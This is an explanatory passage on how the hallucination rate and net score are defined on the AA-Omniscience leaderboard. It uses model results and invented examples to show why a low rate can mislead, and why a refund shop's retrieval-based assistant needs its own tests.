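- **Hallucination rate** is incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted). It leaves out every question that the model got right.
- **Net score** runs from −100 to 100. It rewards correct answers, penalises incorrect ones and is unaffected by abstentions.

On the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest reasoning setting has the highest net score, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79%. If the net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, the model answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly and gave partial answers or abstained on about 9%. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right, is then 12 ÷ 21, or about 57%.

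The lowest hallucination rates, 4%, belong to Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium setting and Gemini 4 Argon. Third, at 8%, is LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model. The table compares Fable 5.2 with two invented models:

| | Correct | Wrong | Partial or abstained | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 67 |
| Invented model that knows little but abstains often | 10% | 7% | 83% | 8% | 3 |
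| Invented model that always abstains | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 |

The second model has a much lower hallucination rate than Fable 5.2, but few people would want to use it. Small models have done well on this measure before. On an earlier version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, a model with about a billion parameters had the lowest rate, 1%.

The definition is easy to misread as a share of all questions. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reported that Carbon hallucinates "4.2% of the time", but that figure covers only the questions Carbon didn't answer correctly. Voss also puts Carbon among the models that got at least 45% of the questions right, so its wrong answers were at most 4.2% of the other 55%, or about 2.3% of all questions.

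Models' net scores have risen quickly. When the benchmark came out in November 2025, the best model scored 4.8, and only three scored above zero. Fable 5.2 scored 67 on a harder set of questions, because Artificial Analysis has since removed those that had become too easy.

### From a model's score to an application's rate

A leaderboard score can't replace the refund shop's own tests. AA-Omniscience measures what a model can recall without documents or tools, while the shop's assistant answers from retrieved pages. Good retrieval could make the assistant's hallucination rate far lower than the model's share of wrong answers on the benchmark. The rate could also be higher if the search often misses the right page, especially if the assistant guesses instead of abstaining. The benchmark also doesn't cover the shop's refund rules.

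The model's settings also matter. When Carbon launched in October 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), from the Chinese business news site Huxiu, gave Carbon's hallucination rate as 11%, while the current leaderboard shows 4% for the medium setting. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) describes launch results for the high reasoning setting, so the difference probably comes from how long the model reasons before answering. A shop that chose Carbon for its 4% rate but ran it on the high setting might get a model that guesses more often.

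A leaderboard is still useful for choosing which models to try. IMDA suggests comparing an application with model leaderboards to see what a reasonable score looks like. The shop could shortlist three models from a leaderboard, connect each to the shop's documents and prompt, and test all three on the same few hundred customer questions. The results might reverse the leaderboard order, since the shop needs a model that answers accurately from a returns page and abstains when the page has no answer.
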